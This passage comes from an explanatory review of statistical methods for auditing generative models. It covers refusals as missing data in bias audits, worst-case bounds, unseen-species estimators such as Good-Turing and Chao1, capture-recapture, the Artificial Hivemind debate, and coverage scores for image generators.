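| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| pyethnicity, a classifier trained on voter files | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

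Haiku has the best conditional accuracy of the three but the worst total accuracy. Its apparent lead over pyethnicity comes from which voters it labeled. On the voters that both tools labeled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%.

The missing labels also distorted estimates about the voters. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabeled but only 18% of Hispanic voters, so its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7% when it was actually 25%. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's race, so they could split this error exactly into 1.6 years from wrong labels and 4.4 years from missing ones.

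Most of the damage came from "Unknown" answers, which a count of open refusals would miss. The instructions allowed this answer, and Haiku gave it for 29% of voters, while openly refusing for another 21%. The "Unknown" answers fell on older Black voters, so the Black voters Haiku did label were too young on average. Giving labeled Black voters more weight would not fix this, because the selection happened within the group.

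### How much the missing answers could matter

Without the true answers, an auditor can still calculate how far the missing ones could move a result. Suppose someone wants to know how accurate Haiku would be if it labeled every voter. At worst all the additional labels would be wrong, and at best they would all be right:

lowest accuracy = coverage × conditional accuracy = 0.505 × 0.893 = 45.1%

highest accuracy = 45.1% + (1 − coverage) = 45.1% + 49.5% = 94.6%

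The gap between these *worst-case bounds* always equals the share of missing answers, so collecting more data will not shrink it if the same share is missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), which builds on the economist Charles Manski's work on such bounds, points out that the bounds are valid but can be too wide to be useful when much of the data is missing.

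Narrowing the bounds on Haiku's overall accuracy requires an assumption or more evidence. The published figures imply that pyethnicity was right about 67% of the time on the voters Haiku left unlabeled, compared with 90% on the others, so the unlabeled voters were harder to classify. If Haiku had matched that 67%, its overall accuracy would have been about 78%. A small experiment by Pipal and colleagues suggests it would have done worse. On a sample of 200 voters, a prompt explaining that the labels were for aggregate research raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on the voters it labeled fell from 80% to 61%. Accuracy across the whole sample rose only from 40% to 50%, so most of the extra labels were wrong unless the original ones had become less accurate.

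The bounds are particularly useful for checking a claim that something is absent. Wyer and colleagues found that 7.0% of GPT-5's completions about men named breast cancer, while none of those about women did. GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the prompts about women. If it had completed them, the share naming breast cancer could have been anywhere from zero to 11.5%. To match the men's rate, about 61% of those additional completions would have had to name it, which is hard to believe. The refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

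Wyer and colleagues go further and call their results for women lower bounds on the true asymmetry, because they reason that the surviving completions are less harmful than the missing ones. That is a plausible assumption, but it concerns text that GPT-5 never produced.

Refusals are missing data only when an auditor wants to know what the model would have said. This uncertainty doesn't affect an audit of what users receive, because the auditor can count a refusal like any other output. Haiku's total accuracy of 45.1%, for example, was measured directly.

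### When the wording decides who gets an answer

Auditors often compare two wordings of the same request, but if they discard refusals, they may be comparing answers to different sets of prompts. Suppose a test has 60 mild prompts and 40 contentious ones. Under the first wording, a model answers every prompt, and its answers are biased for 10% of the mild prompts and 50% of the contentious ones. The second wording makes it refuse all the contentious prompts but doesn't change its answers to the mild ones. The share of biased answers therefore falls from 26% to 10%, although no answer has improved. Statisticians call this *post-treatment selection*, because the change being tested affected which cases stayed in the data.

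Wording can greatly affect who gets an answer. When Pipal and colleagues asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race, Haiku's coverage fell from 50% to 1%. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had Gemma 3 complete sentences from Wikipedia for users who introduced themselves with phrases such as "Black Male" or "White Male". Changing "White" to "Black" raised the estimated chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

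One remedy is to compare only the prompts that got an answer under every condition. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) did this by dropping ten requests so that all ten of its models answered the same set. In the example above, both wordings would then score 10%. That comparison is fair, but it covers only the 60 mild prompts and none of the contentious ones.

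Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) also reported worst-case bounds in *JudgeSense*. They measured how often language models used as judges gave the same verdict when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. On questions about COVID-19 research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests, so its rate of agreement could be from 0.486 to 0.746. They also counted how often a judge answered under one wording and refused under the other, since such a switch is a sign of sensitivity to wording.

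### Recognizing a refusal

All of these calculations depend on identifying refusals correctly. The simplest method, searching for phrases such as "I cannot", misses many of them. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list found only 53 of the 94 refusals, though 93% of the responses it flagged were refusals. A language model trained to recognize refusals found 93% of them, with slightly more false alarms. Phrase lists can work well when researchers fit them to one model. Haq and Saldías built theirs after reading sample responses, and it found 98.5% of the refusals in a hand-checked sample.

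Even good detectors disagree about partial refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained classifier agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of responses, and the annotators disagreed with each other about responses that asked for clarification or admitted a limitation before offering some help. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) ran two automatic judges on large logs of real conversations. They agreed on 89% of responses overall, but in one set of conversations with GPT-4o-mini, the second judge labeled as answers 82% of the responses that the first had labeled as refusals.

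How an audit defines refusal can change which group appears to be refused most. Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 refusals, but only 38 were open ones such as "I cannot", and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Users who introduced themselves as White got the most open refusals (15), while those who introduced themselves as Black got by far the most evasions (630). Some evasions may have occurred because the test prompts were unclear sentence fragments, but that alone would not explain why evasions depended so heavily on the user's stated race.

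Detection errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, all 20 refusals with curly apostrophes concerned North Koreans, as did all four substantive answers that their filter wrongly removed from the first set. An auditor therefore needs to check a sample of responses for each group, including responses that the detector did not flag.

### Reporting refusals and content separately

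There are good reasons to filter out refusals. A refusal contains no view of the group, and a tool built to rate answers will produce noise when it rates a refusal, as HurtLex did. Sometimes refusals also fall outside what a study is examining. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studied how language models change the opinions in posts they edit or draft. Refusals are not posts, so the study removed them "to avoid biasing our results" and reported how often each model refused.

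Kashif and colleagues accept that instruments should not score refusals, but they object to discarding the count. They recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers that the model did give. In their first set, the three models together refused 24% of North Korean prompts and 11% of American ones, and the Llama judge flagged the remaining answers about North Koreans 2.4 times as often as those about Americans. Auditors should also report the refusal rate for each model, since the combined figures don't show that two of the three never refused.

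They also want a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In the first set, 28 answers about Americans and 8 about North Koreans did this. Counting these as refusals would raise the refusal rates to 28% for North Koreans and 27% for Americans, almost eliminating the disparity. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates full refusals, partial refusals and compliance.

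An auditor who needs a headline figure can at least test how much it depends on the refusals. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves refusals out of its main analysis but counts them for each model and condition. It then repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that question. This is a milder check than worst-case bounds because it assumes the missing answers would have been typical.

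Refusal rates should also come from repeated runs. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each of its requests to alter pictures of people five times under identical conditions and found that refusals varied between runs.

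## Estimating the unseen from repeats in a sample

When an auditor runs the same request many times, the answers start to repeat, and the pattern of repeats gives some information about answers that haven't appeared yet. There is probably little left to find if nearly every new output is of a kind already seen, and a lot if many kinds have appeared only once. Statisticians developed ways to estimate how much is left long before language models existed, mostly for counting species or words.

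### When a named thing never appears

Suppose an auditor collects 500 stories from a model and finds no otters. If each story had a probability p of containing one, the chance of 500 independent stories without any would be (1 − p)^500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound for n draws is approximately

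95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

For 500 stories this is 0.6%. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies it to side effects that never occurred in a drug trial and recommends it for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is just as easy, and for 20 draws it gives the 14% that Xia and colleagues quoted.

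Here n must be the number of independent draws. If the 500 stories came from 50 prompts used ten times each, and a prompt's wording almost entirely decides whether an otter can appear, the auditor has only about 50 independent observations of the wider set of possible prompts. The bound for that set is closer to 6% than to 0.6%. A detector that misses three otters in ten would also raise the bound, from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

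The rule also works for a list of things, provided the auditor wrote the list before looking at the sample. If otters, tapirs and herons were all on it and none appeared, their combined probability is also below 0.6%. But the rule doesn't apply to "everything that failed to appear", because the sample determined that list.

### How much probability is still unseen

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds of output that haven't appeared in the sample, which is also the chance that the next output will be of a new kind. The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953.

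To see how it works, set aside one output from a sample of 1,000 and compare it with the other 999. It is new to them only if its kind appears nowhere else, which means that the kind appears exactly once in the whole sample. Doing this for every output in turn gives the share that would have been new:

missing mass ≈ f1 / n

Here f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. Because the sample has n draws, not n − 1, the estimate is biased. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) puts this bias at no more than about 2/n.

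Suppose 1,000 outputs include 40 kinds that appear once and 16 that appear twice. The estimated missing mass, which is the combined probability of all absent kinds, is 40/1,000, or 4%. That is more than ten times the 0.3% upper bound that the rule of three gives for any single absent kind named in advance.

The usual large-sample approximation for the standard error is √(f1 + 2f2)/n, where f2 is the number of kinds seen twice. In this example it is about 0.85 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 2.3% and 5.7%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses one that it credits to McAllester and Ortiz. For 1,000 draws, this guarantee allows an error of 16 points either way, and reducing that to one point takes about 260,000 draws. Better estimators exist, but the gains are modest. Lee and Böhme used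 an automated search to find formulas suited to each sample, whose average squared error was roughly 80% of Good-Turing's.

### How many kinds are still unseen

A missing mass of 4% could be spread over a few dozen kinds or several thousand. The ecologist's usual tool for counting them is the *Chao1* estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

unseen kinds ≥ f1² / (2 f2)

In the example this is 40² / 32, so at least 50 kinds remain unseen. The formula uses only the rarest kinds because common ones contain almost no information about what a sample has missed, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains.

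The inequality comes from comparing three probabilities. If a kind would appear λ times on average in a sample of this size, it appears zero times with probability of about e^(−λ), once with probability λe^(−λ), and twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each expression over all kinds gives the expected values of f0 (the number unseen), f1 and f2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these satisfy f1² ≤ 2f0f2, which gives the bound f0 ≥ f1²/(2f2). The two sides are equal only if every kind is equally likely. The formula would divide by zero when no kind appears exactly twice, so *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* replaces it with f1(f1 − 1)/2 in that case.

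The true number can be far above the bound. A model might produce 193 kinds with a probability of 0.5% each and another 3,500 kinds with a probability of 0.001% each. On average, 1,000 of its outputs would contain about 41 kinds seen once and 16 seen twice, almost the same as in the example. Good-Turing would correctly estimate the missing mass at about 4%. Chao1 would give a lower bound of about 50 unseen kinds, but the actual number would be nearly 3,500. An auditor can therefore estimate how often a new kind will appear much more reliably than how many unseen kinds there are.

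### The birthday test for image generators

Two generated photographs are almost never identical pixel by pixel, so someone has to decide when two images count as the same. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses repeats of this kind to test GANs. The test applies the same reasoning that shows a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. If a generator produces each of N images with equal probability, a batch of s images contains a duplicate with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). That probability reaches one half when s is a little larger than the square root of N.

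The test draws repeated batches of images from a generator. For each batch, software picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks them for near-duplicates. If about half of the batches of size s contain a duplicate, the generator's support, meaning the number of distinct images it can produce, is estimated at about s². DCGAN, a popular design trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, reached that duplicate rate at batches of 400 faces, which implies about 160,000 distinct faces. Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million. A third generator, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, produced duplicates in batches of 50 cars or 50 frogs, but birds required batches of 500. The duplicated images did not closely match anything in the training data, so these generators were not simply copying it.

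The test can't distinguish a small support from an uneven distribution over a large one. Arora and Zhang pointed out that a generator that drew one face 10% of the time and spread the rest over a huge number of others would probably produce a duplicate within 20 images. They argued that such unevenness would be a failure too. That is a fair criticism of the generator, but the duplicates would then be evidence of mode collapse, not that anything was missing. The test also needs sharp images. When they tried it on variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, the faces were too blurred to tell whether two were the same.

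### How much do language models know but not say?

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later estimated this with an alternating sum, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which comes to 75. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) tell this story in *Estimating the number of unseen species* and explain why the method fails over longer periods. For a new sample t times as large as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species seen i times by t^i. When t is 3, each species seen five times adds 243 to the estimate, so small chance variations in the counts make it unreliable.

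Smoothed versions of the estimator reduce these weights. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the smoothed versions work for any distribution up to a t proportional to the logarithm of the original sample size, and that no other method can do fundamentally better.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed estimator to work out how many theorems and diseases nine language models could name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They kept only names that matched an entry in a reference source, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how often each item appeared. They then estimated what a sample 100 times larger would add. The table shows some results for mathematics, for items with "theorem" in their name and for a broader category that also included lemmas, laws, formulas and similar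 items.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | All concepts seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues find this plausible because GPT-4o had more training data. They conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50% of their knowledge, although for theorems the share ranged from 19% to 84%.

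They checked the method by hiding part of the data. From a half, a third or a quarter of the theorem responses, they predicted how many new theorems the rest would contain, and the predictions were close. But these tests only went up to t = 3, and the published totals use t = 100. In theory, the limit on t is proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and the natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of theorem answers requested, is about 13. The theory doesn't specify the constant factor, so 13 isn't a strict limit, but 100 is far beyond what the tests support.

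Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates level off at around t = 80. But the formula levels off whatever the data, because its weights approach fixed numbers as t grows. In the version that uses kinds seen up to six times, these numbers are 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1. The plateau therefore comes from the smoothing and does not show that a model can produce nothing new.

Some estimates in the table also contradict each other. Every theorem is a mathematical concept, so a model's total for theorems shouldn't exceed its total for concepts, but it does for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Similarly, the estimate for Mistral 7B is 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The study gives good evidence that the models could name more than they had, but the totals are too unstable to rank models by.

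### Comparing models at equal coverage

A thousand outputs may include nearly everything that a repetitive model produces but only half of what a varied one does, so comparing samples of equal size makes the varied model look less varied than it is. Ecologists correct for this by comparing samples with equal *sample coverage*, which is 1 minus the missing mass. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives a simple estimate of coverage, 1 − f1/n, and a refinement that also uses f2. Both give 96% for the earlier example. *Rarefaction* then discards outputs at random from the better-covered samples until all the samples have the same coverage.

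Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this method to compare what 27 language models say about 155 topics, from democracy to the Berlin Wall. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests per topic and collected 1.7 million responses. Another language model split these into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. They then measured variety with *Hill-Shannon diversity*, which is

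exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of claims in each group. The result is an effective number of kinds. Ten equally common kinds give 10. A generator that draws dogs half the time and seven other animals equally often gives 5.3 rather than 8, because the excess of dogs lowers the score.

In three of the four model families, newer versions made more varied claims than older ones. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. The first 40 web pages from a Google search had 3,110, or 19% more, and this understates the gap because the pages had lower sample coverage than the models' responses. Giving models web passages to draw on added an average of 657 effective claims. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones.

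These figures don't separate true claims from false ones, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge. A small model that invents many different facts about the Berlin Wall would score well. Karouzos and colleagues found that later versions of Olmo 3 seemed less varied partly because they made fewer mistakes. Differences in the number of mistakes could also explain some of the difference between small and large models here.

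### Asking in two different ways

The dual-system formula used to check the census also works on two lists of outputs from different prompting methods. If a request to name animals produces 120 kinds and a request for stories produces 90, with 60 on both lists, the formula gives an estimated total of 180 kinds, which is 30 more than the two methods found between them.

The model has to stay the same between the two rounds. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in Gaza, calls this condition a closed population. The condition fails if a provider updates its model between rounds. A harder problem is that some kinds are easier to elicit than others by any method. Suppose each method finds 90% of 100 common animals and 20% of 100 rare ones. Each list will then have about 110 kinds, with about 85 on both,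 and the formula will give an estimate of 142 when the true number is 200.

*Mark-Evaluate* (Mordido and Meinel, 2020) was an early use of this formula on generated text, but its aim was to score generators. It mixed real and generated sentences in known numbers, treated sentences with similar embeddings as captures of one another, and scored a generator by how close the estimate came to the known total. Removing whole topics from one set lowered the score, as it should, but the score doesn't estimate how many topics are missing.

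The most careful test on AI systems, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), concerns a different kind of absence. It examined whether capture-recapture could count unrecorded actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In the main experiment, software replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the programs that forwarded the logs, so that some records were really lost. A separate ledger held the true count. The estimate combined these logs with a record of what had changed by the end of each session, and its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to just under the 90% target.

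Without the record of final changes, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the two remaining sets of logs tended to lose the same actions. In further tests, with simulated losses, the method failed in several other ways:

- When software matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, the success rate in one setting fell from 95% to 40%.
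- When agents ran many actions through a single tool whose contents no log listed separately, it was 76%.
- When logs lost 12 actions at a time instead of one, it was 56%.
- When logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final record, it was 19%.

None of these failures was visible in the estimates. In the last case, the intervals barely widened. Theodoro therefore recommends checking the design of the logging system rather than the formula's output.

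Two rewordings of one request can fail together, as the two sets of logs did. A better second method would elicit outputs in a different way, for example by asking the model to continue unfinished texts rather than produce lists.

### Kinds with no probability, and what counts as a kind

All these estimates describe the model's own output distribution under the prompts and settings used. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao's formula to language models, says its results concern what "this sampling process has not yet drawn". A kind with zero probability doesn't affect the counts, so the estimates can't detect it. The generator that never draws otters or tapirs would produce each of its other eight animals dozens of times in 1,000 pictures, so f1 would be zero. Good-Turing would then estimate the missing mass as zero, and Chao1 would estimate zero unseen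 kinds. Both estimates are correct for what the generator produces, but they don't show that two animals are absent.

Real models can look complete in the same way. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and every time they gave Euclid's proof. Mathematicians know at least 200 others. The repeats alone suggest that there is nothing more to find, although with only ten draws the other proofs could have a combined probability as high as 26%. The gap was visible only by comparison with an outside list of proofs. An outside list also revealed a gap when Kirsten and colleagues asked for writing about a famous physicist. In 100 attempts, models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list.

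The estimates also depend on how the auditor defines a kind. If every different wording counts as a separate kind, almost all of 1,000 stories will be unique and the missing mass will be near 100%, but if the only kind is "story about an animal", the missing mass will be zero. If ten of the 40 kinds seen once in the earlier example turn out to be rewordings of common ones, the missing mass falls from 4% to 3%. The minimum number of unseen kinds falls further, from 50 to 28, because its formula squares f1. Wright and colleagues estimated that their software left out about 14% of the claims that belonged in an existing group. Such errors tend to create false singletons and make a model look more varied than it is.

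### Do models all give the same answers?

A recent dispute centers on what counts as the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. They gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 responses per model to each request, and compared the responses' embeddings using *cosine similarity*, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts with matching embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, a plot of the results appeared to show two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

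As a reference for the scores, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired responses, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs mostly answer different questions, so any two sensible answers to the same question would look similar by comparison. They used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls its random-pair figure "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline".

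The stricter comparison doesn't remove the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also labeled what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original responses and found no second large group. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so the description of two groups was wrong partly because the answers were even more concentrated than it implied. But the same responses contained 144 different comparisons, many of them from one model that tended to answer with long lists. In the terms used here, this is strong evidence of mode collapse but not of mode dropping, since the rare metaphors do appear. Time was also an unusually uniform subject, among the least varied of the 12 they tested.

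Neither study had a human baseline, and people might also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of them. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used an existing collection in which volunteers had answered the same prompts, with about three answers to each. They compared these with responses from 23 models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Comparing the first figure with the third sets one model against several people, which Davey and colleagues defend because many users consult the same model. Comparing the second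 with the third is a fairer test of whether models resemble one another more than people do, and they did in every language except Basque.

This is the best evidence so far that the uniformity is real. Responses from the same model also shared more short sequences of letters than human answers did, even after Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters, so the uniformity isn't just an effect of the embeddings. But shared letters and similar embeddings can both reflect a common style. Models might present different ideas in the same polished format, and three volunteers might express the same idea in very different ways. The smallest models also scored as diverse in some languages because they produced gibberish.

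Simple changes to the prompt can vary the style of responses much more than their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors in five new ways, for instance by telling them to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The embeddings became much more varied, and under the strongest wordings the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and the share of responses they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

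## Coverage scores that compare generated samples with a reference set

Comparing a generator's output with a reference set that contains otters can reveal that otters are missing, which looking for repeats in the output can't do. The auditor places the real and generated pictures in the same embedding, where similar pictures lie close together, and checks whether each real otter has a generated picture nearby. Several scores measure this kind of coverage, and they can give very different results for the same generator.

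### Why a single distance is not enough

The most popular score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), doesn't check individual pictures at all. It takes its embedding from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and summarizes each set of pictures by its mean and covariance. It then measures the distance between two normal distributions (bell curves) with those means and covariances. If the embedding were a single number, the formula would be

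FID = (difference between means)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

Suppose the real data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 leaves out most of the unusual examples at either end. Another, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3, includes them but also makes many examples that are too extreme. Both have an FID of 1, so the score can't distinguish missing content from poor quality.

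Other single distances have the same limitation. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) compared 500 brain scans from a diffusion model with 500 real ones. The diffusion model's scans had a much smaller measured distance from the real scans than a weaker generator's did (0.073 against 0.216). But only 38% of the real scans had one of the diffusion model's scans nearby, compared with 97% when the test used a second group of real scans instead.

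### Precision, recall, density and coverage

The alternative is to measure quality and completeness separately. Recall measures completeness as the probability that a real item lies within the generator's support. *Precision* measures quality as the probability that a generated item lies within the support of the real distribution. The ten-animal generator has a recall of 0.8, and its precision is 1 if it draws its eight kinds well.

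Nobody knows the exact support of either distribution, so the usual method approximates it with balls around the sampled points. For recall, the steps are:

1. Embed the real and generated pictures with the same network.
2. Around each generated point, draw a ball that just reaches its kth nearest neighbor among the other generated points.
3. Count the real points that lie inside at least one ball, and divide by the total number of real points.

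Precision is computed like recall, but with the real and generated sets swapped. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing precision and recall with density and coverage. Density and coverage both use balls centered on the real points, each extending to the kth nearest other real point.

| Score | Balls around | What it measures |
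|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real points | Share of generated points inside at least one ball |
| Density | Real points | Average number of balls that contain a generated point, divided by k |
| Recall | Generated points | Share of real points inside at least one ball |
| Coverage | Real points | Share of balls that contain at least one generated point |

Recall and coverage can give very different results, even though they sound almost identical. Suppose k is 1, the real points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generated points are 1 and 20. The generated points are 19 apart, so each of their balls has a radius of 19. The ball around 1 spans −18 to 20 and contains every real point, so recall is 6/6.

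For coverage, the ball around each real point has a radius of 1, the distance to its nearest real neighbor. The generated point at 1 lies in the balls around 0, 1 and 2 (counting the edge as inside). The balls around 10, 11 and 12 contain no generated points, so coverage is 3/6. The generator has missed half of the real data, but recall doesn't reflect this because one bad output at 20 made the balls around the generated points very large.

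Density has a similar weakness as a measure of quality. The point at 1 lies in three balls and the point at 20 lies in none, so density is 1.5. This is higher than the 1 that a perfect generator would average, even though half of the output is bad.

### What happens when content disappears

Nishankar and colleagues found the same problem with recall in their brain scans. They removed generated scans at random, a fifth of the original set at a time, and recalculated recall and coverage with k at 5. After they had removed 80% of the scans, recall had risen from 0.086 to 0.308, while coverage had fallen from 0.384 to 0.152. Recall rose with features from any of the embedding network's twelve layers, so the cause was recall's formula. With fewer generated scans left, each one's fifth-nearest neighbor was farther away, so the balls around them grew and took in more real scans. Coverage avoids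 this problem because its balls depend only on the real scans, so removing generated scans can empty balls but can't enlarge them.

The study presents this as a test of mode dropping, but removing scans at random doesn't remove any particular kind of scan. The generator's output distribution stayed the same throughout, and only the sample size changed. Even a perfect generator's coverage would have fallen. To see by how much, suppose there are *a* generated points for every real one, and consider the k points nearest to a real point, whichever set they come from. The real point's ball contains no generated point only if all k of them are real. In large samples each is real with probability 1/(1 + a), so for a perfect generator

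expected coverage ≈ 1 − 1/(1 + a)^k

Naeem and colleagues derived the exact formula for finite samples. With k = 5 and sets of equal size, it gives a coverage of 0.969 (1 − 1/32). If the auditor discards 80% of the generated set, coverage drops to about 0.60. The brain-scan experiment therefore shows that recall can move in the wrong direction, but not that coverage can detect a missing kind of scan.

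Naeem and colleagues ran tests that did remove particular kinds of sample, starting with ten clusters of artificial points in 64 dimensions and a generated set that matched them. When they removed clusters from the generated set one at a time, recall and coverage both fell. When they instead moved points from nine clusters into the tenth, shrinking all nine at once, coverage fell gradually, but recall didn't change until the tenth cluster held 90% of the points. Recall was as slow to change here as in the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, partly because a cluster with a few points left is still within the generator's support.

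Recall has two other faults that are harder to excuse. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and generated points from the same distribution, recall was only 0.67 out of 1. They also set aside the most unusual tenth or so of the face and bedroom pictures generated by StyleGAN, a group that contained more distorted pictures. Putting these back raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%.

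Researchers still report recall for new image generators. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that makes each image in a single step. The paper's main result is an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and it reports precision and recall in an appendix.

### Scores that count how many examples are nearby

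Ordinary coverage is too high for kinds that a generator produces rarely, because a single generated picture can fall inside many balls. The formula above also applies within any kind whose pictures lie well apart from the others. If a generator draws otters perfectly but only half as often as it should, about 87% of the real otters will still count as covered. At a tenth of the proper rate, 38% will.

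Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count the generated points in the ball around each real sample instead of only checking whether there is at least one. A ball with k or more points gets full credit, and a ball with two gets 2/5 when k is 5. The average credit doesn't fall linearly as a generator gets worse, so they calculate its expected value for every possible number of good samples and use those values to convert it into a score that does. If half of the generated pictures are noise and the other half are perfect, *Clipped Coverage* is 0.5, while ordinary coverage would still be 0.87.

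Their *Clipped Density* limits each generated point's credit to 1 and caps the radius of every ball at the median. Without the cap, a few unusual pictures in the reference set can have very large balls. RESFLOW, a generator of small pictures, had a density of 2.47, which would normally indicate excellent quality, even though 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real pictures contained no generated picture. Four balls contained more than 10,000 each, including one around an almost entirely gray picture of a ship and another around a picture of a camouflaged cat. The generator's Clipped Density was 0.00.

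Salvy and colleagues argue that their scores have an absolute meaning, so that a set scoring 0.4 is as good as one with 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The best generators reached only about 0.4 on two standard datasets, one of small images and one of faces. They acknowledge that a generator whose images are all slightly wrong could also score 0.4, so the score doesn't mean that 60% of the images are bad. The best scores also seem to rise with the size of the training set, up to 1.0 for Clipped Density on ImageNet. A low score can therefore indicate a problem without showing whether entire kinds of image are missing.

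*CADMA* separates more of these possibilities. It uses balls around the real points, with radii capped at the mean, and pairs each real point with a generated point inside its ball. No point can belong to more than one pair, and an algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. With equal numbers of real and generated points, this gives three scores:

- *Matched coverage* is the number of pairs divided by the number of real points.
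- The *dropping score* is ordinary coverage, calculated with the capped balls, minus matched coverage. It measures real points that have a generated point nearby but not one of their own.
- The *collapse score* is the number of generated points that lie in some ball but have no partner, divided by the number of real points.

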